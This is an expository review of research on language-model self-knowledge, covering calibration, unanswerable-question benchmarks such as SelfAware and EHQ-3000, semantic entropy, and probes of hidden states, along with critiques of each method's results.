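# Later tests of whether language models know what they don't know

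## The 2022 claim and tests with questions a model cannot answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. It nearly always answers factual questions fluently, and its wrong answers usually read just like its right ones. People who rely on those answers would like a measurable signal of whether each one is right. Researchers call such a signal self-knowledge, or ask whether a model "knows what it knows". The signal can be a probability, a turn of phrase or a pattern of numbers inside the model.

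Much of the research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It concluded that large models can mostly judge whether their own answers are right, and can learn to predict which questions they will get right. Later studies have tested this in four main ways: asking questions no model can answer, sampling many answers and measuring how far they disagree, reading the model's internal states, and letting the model decline to answer.

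### Calibration, P(True) and P(IK)

The first finding in 2022 concerned calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 50 answers with 80% confidence each, about 40 of them are right. Researchers often summarize calibration in one number, the expected calibration error, by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of zero means perfect calibration, and 0.10 means confidence is off by ten percentage points on average.

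Kadavath and colleagues took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. When the model could see the lettered options, the largest model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct across a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the 52-billion-parameter model picked that option too rarely. This complicates the larger claim, because a model can do well on ordinary multiple choice just by ranking the options against each other, while "none of the above" requires it to judge each option by itself.

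In the second method, the model answers a question without being given options. The researchers then show it the question with that answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True". Without worked examples, P(True) was near 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the average answer. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as computer code.

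Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of two thirds.

Researchers measure how well such a score picks out errors with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every wrong answer above every right one gives 1. If two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible wrong–right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. For example, a model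 that put 60% on every answer and got 60% of them right would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

For P(IK), the comparison is between questions the model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong. The largest model had these AUROCs:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
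| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Completing a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A model trained on trivia alone separated its right and wrong answers well on trivia and arithmetic, but not much better than chance on passage completion and word problems. Calibration on new tasks was also often poor. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave low P(IK) scores to nearly every item. Kadavath and colleagues described the generalization as partial, though some of it is striking. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when they put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question, although the training had included no such articles.

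They also raised a doubt that recurs in most of the later work, which is that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than anything specific to the model. To check, they took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Each model's score therefore carried some information about that model, but the difference was only about six points.

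Nearly all of these results came from base models, which have learned only to predict text. The assistants people use have also gone through post-training, which trains them to follow instructions and give answers people like. Kadavath and colleagues tested one such model and found it badly calibrated, although flattening its probabilities by a fixed amount largely corrected this.

More recent work has found the same split. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six recent open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Post-training, together with the usual chat format, raised average accuracy from 68% to 73%, but it also raised average calibration error from about 0.06 to 0.22. For Qwen3 30B, one of the stronger models, the error rose from 0.040 to 0.137.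 P(True) also depended on who seemed to have written the answer. The post-trained models rated the same answer about 16 points higher when it appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that many post-trained models consistently put almost all their probability on a single letter, so that probability no longer helps distinguish reliable answers from doubtful ones. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did not. The link between calibration and model size may not be general either. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which measures calibration over the meanings of answers, even base models with a billion parameters or fewer do well.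 The 2022 multiple-choice result therefore still holds for base models, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives much the same summary, but the result does not carry over to assistants by default.

### SelfAware: questions nobody can answer

The year after the Anthropic paper, Yin, Sun and colleagues tried a more direct test in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). They worried that P(IK), which needs special training, would not transfer between tasks, so they looked only at what models write. If a question has no answer, a model with self-knowledge should write something like "the answer is unknown".

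Their dataset, SelfAware, has 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. For the unanswerable part they collected 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept those that three annotators, working separately, all judged unanswerable. The answerable questions came from three existing datasets, and the researchers picked the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. Going by a sample of 100, the unanswerable questions fall into five categories:

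- no scientific consensus (25%)
- imagination about the future (15%)
- completely subjective (27%)
- too many variables (10%)
- philosophical (23%)

"What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" is an example from the second category.

Yin and colleagues scored the replies automatically. They collected 16 reference sentences that express uncertainty, such as "There is much debate" and "I'm not sure", and used a program to measure how similar the replies were to them in meaning. A reply counted as uncertain if any part of it had a similarity above 0.75 to any reference sentence. They chose this threshold by comparing the program's labels with hand labels on 100 replies. At 0.75, the program identified 85% of the uncertain replies and labeled no others as uncertain. The reference sentences all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, so the program may miss uncertainty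 that other models express in different words, as the researchers acknowledged.

The final score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Precision is the share of the questions the model treated as unanswerable that really are unanswerable. Recall is the share of the unanswerable questions that the model treated as unanswerable.

When given an instruction but no examples, GPT-4 scored 75.47%, the highest of the 20 models. Two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. Scores rose with model size, and instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions. The tuned 13-billion-parameter Vicuna also scored higher than the untuned 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised scores too, by almost 28 points for the largest GPT-3 model.

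GPT-4's F1 of 75% is well above the 47% that a program would get by calling every question unanswerable, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 1,032/3,369, or 30.6%. The comparison with people is much less reliable. GPT-4 answered only 100 questions and the volunteers judged 100, and the volunteers' results look odd. Their recalls, 78.26% and 76.81%, correspond to 54 and 53 out of 69, which means that 69 of their 100 questions were counted as the ones to identify. A random draw from SelfAware should contain about 31 unanswerable questions and 69 answerable ones.

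The sample may have been lopsided, in which case calling every question unanswerable would have scored 0.82, barely below the volunteers. Or the volunteers' scores may be for identifying the answerable questions. In that case, recalculating them for the unanswerable questions would give about 72% and 76%, level with GPT-4. Either way, the reported nine-point gap between GPT-4 and people deserves little weight.

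Some of the improvement from instructions and examples could come from models picking up the wording the scoring program checks for. The instruction allowed the model to reply "The answer is unknown," which is word for word the first of the 16 reference sentences, and the worked examples of unanswerable questions ended with nearly the same phrase. The benefit of instruction tuning is also hard to reconcile with the calibration results above, where post-training made calibration worse, though a model can hedge more often on unanswerable questions while its confidence on ordinary ones becomes less reliable.

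### Reading the question or knowing oneself

The main objection to SelfAware comes from Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They point out that its labels are the same for every model. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable for a person or a model of any size, however much they know about mountains. A model can therefore score well through reading comprehension, without any self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues had a weaker form of this doubt about P(IK). Seo and colleagues also measured how much of error prediction in other datasets comes from the question alone.

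The answerable questions have the same problem. Yin and colleagues reasoned that models had probably learned the answers, since they are in Wikipedia. But GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of these questions correctly. If it had written "I don't know" for one of the others, that would have been an accurate statement about itself, but SelfAware would have counted it as a mistake. A GPT-4 with perfect self-knowledge would have declined every unanswerable question and exactly the answerable ones it got wrong. Across the whole dataset, that comes to about 2,370 refusals, with a precision of 0.44 and an F1 of 0.61, which is lower than the real GPT-4's F1.

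Recognising that a question has no proper answer is still useful, because a model that confidently names the fastest vehicle of 2050 is misleading. But it is a different skill from recognising what is beyond the model's own abilities, and there is now direct evidence that a model can be good at one without being good at the other. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a mixture of questions. Some had no proper answer, including the unanswerable part of SelfAware. Others had a definite answer but were very hard without a search engine or other tools. The model could answer, label the question as flawed, or label it as beyond its own abilities. A question counted as beyond a model's abilities if that model got it wrong, so the correct labels for these questions differed between models.

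On the knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 72.0 for recognizing flawed questions and 29.0 for recognizing its own limits. Qwen3-8B had 69.8 and 4.0. The gap was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4, which had 74.2 and 67.4. One typical error was to treat a lack of knowledge as a flaw in the question. For example, models often said that a precise but obscure question about a joke removed from a Wikipedia page was vague.

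Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. On maths problems, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but its F1 score for recognising its own limits was 0.0, compared with 84.8 for the ordinary version. Ren and colleagues suggest that models optimised for strong reasoning may tend to assume that a solution must exist, and so attribute their own failures to faults in the question.

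SelfAware is still used, sometimes in a weaker form. *Abstain-R1* (2026) counts only refusals on the unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

### EHQ-3000: questions beyond the model

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, September 2026) presents a successor benchmark, EHQ-3000, that moves away from questions about taste and philosophy. It has 750 questions of each of four kinds. The first kind asks about invented people, places, organisations, concepts or works, so the question rests on a false premise. The other three kinds have definite answers that the model should not know. They ask about events after its training data ends, very obscure facts, and values that the researchers removed from a document supplied with the question.

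A program sorts each reply into one of four classes: a refusal, a hedged answer, an unhedged right answer or an unhedged wrong one. The overall score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient or EHQ, is a weighted sum:

EHQ = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of unhedged errors + 0.25 × calibration

Restraint is the share of replies that are refusals or hedged answers. The second term is 1 minus the share of all replies that are unhedged wrong answers. Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error on the unhedged answers, based on a confidence that the model states separately. The researchers chose the weights in advance because they judged that unhedged wrong answers do the most harm.

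Across 14 models, EHQ scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet, and the four Claude models took the top four places. To check whether the weaker models were just unable to use information in front of them, Şenol and colleagues put the missing values back into 259 of the documents and asked again. The models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 right, although it had come twelfth on EHQ with 0.41. So the differences in EHQ do not come from an inability to read a value from a document, but they could still reflect some more demanding ability that this deliberately easy check would not reveal.

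The component scores are more informative than the total. Claude 4.5 Haiku held back most often, on 86% of questions, with middling calibration on the rest (0.58). GPT-5.4-mini held back on only 28% and had the second-best calibration (0.63). Models that did well on one kind of question also did not always do well on another. Those that did well on invented entities tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, but Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities and first on the documents with missing values. With only 14 models, this evidence is suggestive at best.

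Şenol and colleagues wanted models to answer without reasoning first. The service they used to access the models offered no way to request this, so they discarded any reply for which the provider reported reasoning, which excluded some newer models from the comparison. The scores therefore do not show how models behave when they can reason first, and the results of Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning could raise or lower the scores.

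The automatic sorting is also rough. Two people labelled 560 replies and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41 for the four classes, and 0.67 for the simpler split between holding back and answering outright. It understated restraint by 14 points on average, and by less for the Claude models than for the others. The four Claude models still ranked highest when the same sample was scored with the human labels, but in a different order, so the broad ranking seems more reliable than the exact scores.

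A more basic problem is that a model can score well by refusing to answer. The document questions include a check against this. Models declined to answer in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing, and answered when it was there. The other three kinds of question have no answerable counterparts, such as questions about real institutes to match those about invented ones. A model that refused every question would get full marks for restraint and for avoiding errors, but its total score would be undefined because it would have no answers to measure calibration on. A model that refused all but one would score at least 0.75, or very nearly, whatever its calibration, which is enough for fifth place.

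Seo and colleagues' objection also still applies in part. Asking about a value missing from a document again tests reading comprehension. A question about an invented institute comes closer to testing self-knowledge, since the model has to withhold an answer when its training gave it nothing to draw on. But the benchmark still treats all 3,000 questions as unanswerable for all 14 models, which is wrong for the questions about obscure facts. The models answered 23.6% of those correctly and without hedging, and each such answer lowered the model's restraint score.

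## Sampling many answers: semantic entropy and its limits

Another way to test a model is to ask it the same question several times. A model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it computes, so its answers can differ from one run to the next. If ten runs give ten different dates for a battle, at least nine of the dates are wrong. This test works on ordinary questions, and its results depend on the model being tested, unlike the fixed labels in SelfAware.

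Sampled answers are difficult to compare because they can differ in wording and still agree in meaning. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy, a measure that ignores differences in wording. Their group at Oxford then reported larger tests in *Nature* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*).

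The 2024 paper uses semantic entropy to look for one kind of error, which it calls confabulation. A confabulated answer is wrong and arbitrary, so it changes when someone asks again. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

### How semantic entropy works

The method has four steps:

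1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A second language model makes this judgment with the question in view, so that "Paris" can match "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get p(c), the probability of that meaning.
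4. Compute SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), using natural logarithms and summing over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If the three count as different answers, the entropy is 0.94. Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Most of the original entropy came from different phrasings of the same answer.

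Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that counts answers instead. If ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning, the group probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. This version performed about as well as the one that uses probabilities.

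The grouping is imperfect. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 generated answers by hand, and their grouping program was right for 92.7% on one question set and 95.5% on another. In one example from the 2024 paper, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. A question with several good answers, such as "Name a European capital", would also get a high score even if the model knew the answers.

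Ten samples can also miss rarer meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the count-based score from ten samples underestimates, on average, the semantic entropy from 100 samples. They borrowed a correction that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n samples fall into k groups, f of which contain a single answer, the correction estimates the number of possible meanings as kn/(n − f). For groups of 7, 2 and 1, that is 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3. But when all ten samples agree, the estimate is exactly 1, so the correction can't detect uncertainty that doesn't appear in the samples.

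### The 2024 tests

Farquhar and colleagues used five question sets: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school-level maths. They left out the supporting passages that come with some sets, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Six open models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, each answered 400 test questions from each set, giving 30 combinations of model and question set. For each question, the researchers sampled one answer with very little randomness and treated it as the model's best answer, which GPT-4 compared with the reference answer. They then sampled ten more answers to compute the semantic entropy.

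These are the average AUROCs for predicting which of the best answers were wrong:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy, without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Simplified version of P(IK) | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average scores also stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. The test counted every wrong answer, including those a model repeats each time, so Farquhar and colleagues regard these scores as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

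They also measured rejection accuracy, which is the accuracy of the answers that remain after a system withholds its most doubtful ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a program withholds the 20 answers with the highest semantic entropy. If 16 of those 20 were wrong, 56 of the remaining 80 are right, and accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. Semantic entropy also did better than the other methods on this measure, averaged over all possible cut-offs.

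Longer texts need an extra step, because two versions of a paragraph may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They split the biographies into 150 claims, checked them by hand, and found that 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions, with the original claim counted among the answers.

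This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than an adapted P(True), although P(True) gave slightly higher rejection accuracy once the system withheld more than 20% of the claims. The test was small, with only 45 false claims from 21 biographies. Part of the success may also come from GPT-4 openly stating that it lacked the information, because the program assigned the maximum uncertainty if more than half of GPT-4's answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

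### Do models know that they know?

Farquhar and colleagues concluded that language models are even better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, and that "they just don't know they know what they don't know". Their best evidence is the P(True) result. In that test, the prompt listed the model's own sampled answers before asking whether the best one was true. Even with those answers in the prompt, the model's judgment predicted errors less well than a program that measured how much the answers disagreed.

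The comparison with P(IK) is weaker. Kadavath and colleagues had trained a whole language model to estimate P(IK). Kuhn and colleagues didn't have the hardware to do that, and the 2024 study used a much simpler classifier instead, a logistic regression on the numbers in the model's final layer. That classifier did worse when the researchers trained it on one question set and tested it on another, as the original P(IK) often had. But its score of 0.687 doesn't show how the original method would have done on these questions.

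P(True) also improved with model size, while semantic entropy stayed about the same. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that P(True) might become more competitive for very capable models on subjects they understand well. The largest model in the 30 combinations was LLaMA 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters, which is old and weak by current standards, so the nine-point gap may not hold for the models people use now.

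A spread of answers may not count as knowledge at all, since a die also gives varied results and knows nothing. But a model's answers vary more on questions it gets wrong, while a die varies equally whatever the question. The model's probabilities therefore do carry information about its reliability, although in these experiments an outside program had to extract it. The 2024 results are better evidence that this information exists than that the model knows what it doesn't know.

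### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, citing misconceptions learned from training data and systematic mistakes in reasoning as examples.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) directly studied wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. They call a wrong default answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise. For each kind of error, they built a test set with equal numbers of wrong and right answers and measured how well several detectors distinguished the two. Some of the detectors were probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally while processing an answer.

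For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on another question set | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

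The pattern was similar for the other three models and on trivia questions. Across all eight combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, because self-consistent errors have a semantic entropy at or near zero. Some right answers vary a little and so look more doubtful than these errors, which can push the AUROC below 0.5.

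The drops in the other detectors' performance are more informative, because they don't follow from the definition of self-consistent errors. Even the probes, which don't use repeated samples, were worse at telling right answers from self-consistent errors than from inconsistent ones. The probe trained on the same questions also beat semantic entropy on inconsistent errors in six of the eight combinations. That probe was a small neural network applied to the most useful layer, which made it stronger than the logistic regression in the 2024 study. Semantic entropy led in that study partly because it was compared with a weaker method.

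Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. As models improve, then, sampling misses a growing share of their remaining errors.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that in some question sets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero for every unanimous answer, so its AUROC on them is 0.50. Ma and colleagues kept the sampling and grouping but replaced the probabilities with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. On unanimous answers from two models, this gave AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67, which is better than guessing but still a weak signal.

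Consulting a second model helps more, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's internal numbers. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores, with the weight chosen on separate validation questions.

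Using a second model raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors in every combination, but these errors remained harder to detect than inconsistent ones. The gain was sometimes small. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.840 with Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, and to 0.879 with Llama-3.1-70B.

The remedy may also have little to do with self-knowledge. With Llama-3.1-70B as the second model, its probe alone scored 0.874, nearly as much as the combination. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight on the first model's own probe was zero. A larger model with more scientific knowledge can usefully detect a smaller model's mistakes, but this is little evidence of how well the smaller model can detect its own.

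### Post-training and near-certain errors

Post-training may make this problem worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had already found that it damaged calibration on multiple-choice questions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how it affects errors in free-form answers. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words, or pieces of words, in the answer.

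The base models each made between 38 and 104 errors with confidence of 95% or more. The post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many, depending on the pair. Post-trained models also gave more right answers at that confidence, so these multiples exaggerate how much more often a user would find a confident answer wrong. The share of answers with at least 95% confidence that were wrong rose from 3–4% in the base models to 10–26% in the post-trained ones. The base models were therefore about as reliable as their confidence implied, but the post-trained models were much less reliable than theirs implied.

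The exact size of the increase is uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, the main results show 50 errors before post-training and 1,768 after, a 35-fold rise. Another comparison in the same paper, with the same two models and number of questions, shows 92 and 924, a 10-fold rise. Both increases are large, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the 35-fold figure.

Some of the increase comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models a bare question-and-answer prompt, near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. They also followed one openly documented model, Tülu 3, through its training:

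| Stage | Errors with at least 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63 |
| After training on example conversations | 258 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 621 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 852 |

Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the preference stage. A common method, direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by minimizing −log σ(βΔ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and β is a positive constant. Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss keeps shrinking as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it by pushing the two probabilities further apart, even if the model has no knowledge that would justify the difference.

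They tested this by capping βΔ. When they trained Mistral-7B for eight passes over the same data, the cap reduced near-certain errors from 2,409 to 1,559. After a single pass, it reduced them only from 1,630 to 1,591. Unlimited growth in Δ therefore seems to matter under prolonged training, but it can't be the whole explanation, since near-certain errors in Tülu 3 had already quadrupled before preference training began.

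Many of these errors also recur when the model is sampled again. Mistral-7B repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases at a temperature of 0.7, a moderate level of randomness, and in 44% at 1.0. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5 and Farquhar and colleagues at 1.0, so some errors that were self-consistent in Tan's study would have varied in Farquhar's. But more randomness barely helped to detect the near-certain errors. Measuring agreement between samples gave an AUROC of 0.54 at 0.7 and 0.55 at 1.0, presumably because right answers also varied more.

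Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. This doesn't establish that the method fails on assistants in general, because both figures come from a passage about errors made with at least 95% confidence, and the paper doesn't state which answers they cover. Its appendices contain no matching result for semantic entropy. The closest is a test of agreement between samples, which gave 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B on 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model, all with at least 95% confidence.

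The 0.51 therefore very probably applies only to near-certain answers. Other studies support this reading. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 on the six models in the 2024 tests, all of which were post-trained. Ma and colleagues measured 0.70 and 0.72 on two full question sets with Qwen3-8B, one of the post-trained models that Huang and colleagues used. If the 0.78 for base models also covers only near-certain answers, it is based on at most about a hundred errors per model.

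Even among near-certain answers, the model's probabilities carry some information that the samples don't. Huang and colleagues computed the entropy of the final layer's probabilities over possible next words, which takes only one run of the model. This entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. Withholding the fifth of near-certain answers with the highest entropy modestly raised accuracy on the rest, from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

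## Reading the model's internal states

Huang and colleagues' entropy measure used only the probabilities from a model's final layer. Probes, like the ones Tan and colleagues trained, can use the model's hidden states, which are long lists of numbers computed at every layer for each word or piece of a word. Llama-2-7B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. If those numbers differ between right and wrong answers, a probe can learn to spot errors from a single run of the model.

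### How a probe works

Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers and have the model answer them.
2. Grade each answer as right or wrong.
3. For each answer, record the hidden state h at a chosen layer and word position.
4. Fit p(correct) = σ(w·h + b), where σ is the same function as in the preference-training loss above and turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
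5. Test the probe on questions that played no part in the fitting.

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimize the total of −log p over the right answers and −log(1 − p) over the wrong ones. This doesn't change the language model. If w·h + b comes to 1.1 for a new answer, the probe gives that answer a 75% chance of being right. Some researchers replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns.

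A probe measures different things at different word positions. A probe at the end of the question predicts whether the model will answer correctly, much as P(IK) does. A probe at the end of the answer estimates whether the written answer is correct, which is closer to P(True). Seo and colleagues prefer the earlier position for studying self-knowledge, because a later probe may partly reflect reading comprehension of the question and answer.

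Probe results also depend on the training labels. Some researchers train probes on true and false statements, whoever wrote them, to look for a sign of truth. Others train them on how much the model's answers vary, to look for its uncertainty. Truth and certainty can differ, because a model can be certain of a myth it has learned thoroughly or uncertain about a guess that happens to be right.

### The case for hidden self-knowledge

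Much of this work starts from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling in facts from tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by swapping in another element's number. They ran the sentences through two language models, trained small neural networks on the hidden states from five topics, and tested the networks on the sixth.

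At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama's accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. The same kind of network trained on the output of BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached only 54%, so the wording of the sentences probably doesn't explain the result. Asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples, also gave 54%.

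Those sentences came from outside the model, but Azaria and Mitchell also tested 245 statements that OPT had written itself. The best AUROC on these was 0.76, compared with 0.60 for BERT. Accuracy was 64%, and rose to 71% when they used some of the statements to choose a better cutoff. These results show a real signal, but they don't justify the word "lying" in the title, because nothing in the experiment shows that OPT represented the truth while writing a falsehood. Azaria and Mitchell note that detecting whether a model is unsure may be more useful in practice.

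The probe was also sensitive to phrasing. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 99% chance of being true, but only 5% when the sentence used the rare word "basketeer" instead. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same kind of probe on altered versions of true and false statements and concluded that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues studied answers that models wrote themselves and found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated in the words that state it. In "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine", that word is "Paris". Probes placed there detected errors considerably better than probes placed at the end of the sentence. But the probes transferred poorly from one dataset to another, so the researchers concluded that models don't represent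 truth in a single, universal way.

Their most striking result concerns models that encode the right answer but still give a wrong one. They sampled many answers to each question and let a probe choose among them. The probe sometimes picked the right answer to a question that the model usually got wrong. This is the best evidence that models "know more than they show", though it needs careful interpretation. The right answer had to be among the samples, so the model did produce it occasionally. The hidden states evidently contain something that separates the right answer from the wrong one the model usually gives, but the probe had to learn from graded answers, which the model never saw, to find it.

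Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear probe without grading any answers. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy, and labeled it high or low. They then fitted the probe to predict that label from the hidden state of one answer. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the model, while computing semantic entropy takes about ten.

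The probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and questions. This is a different task from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The probes did only slightly worse when applied at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical question set with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to those can't differ much in meaning, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the format.

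A further test makes it unlikely that format alone explains the probe's results. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, the model's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions, which had clustered around a 90% chance of high entropy, also fell, even though it had not been trained on such passages.

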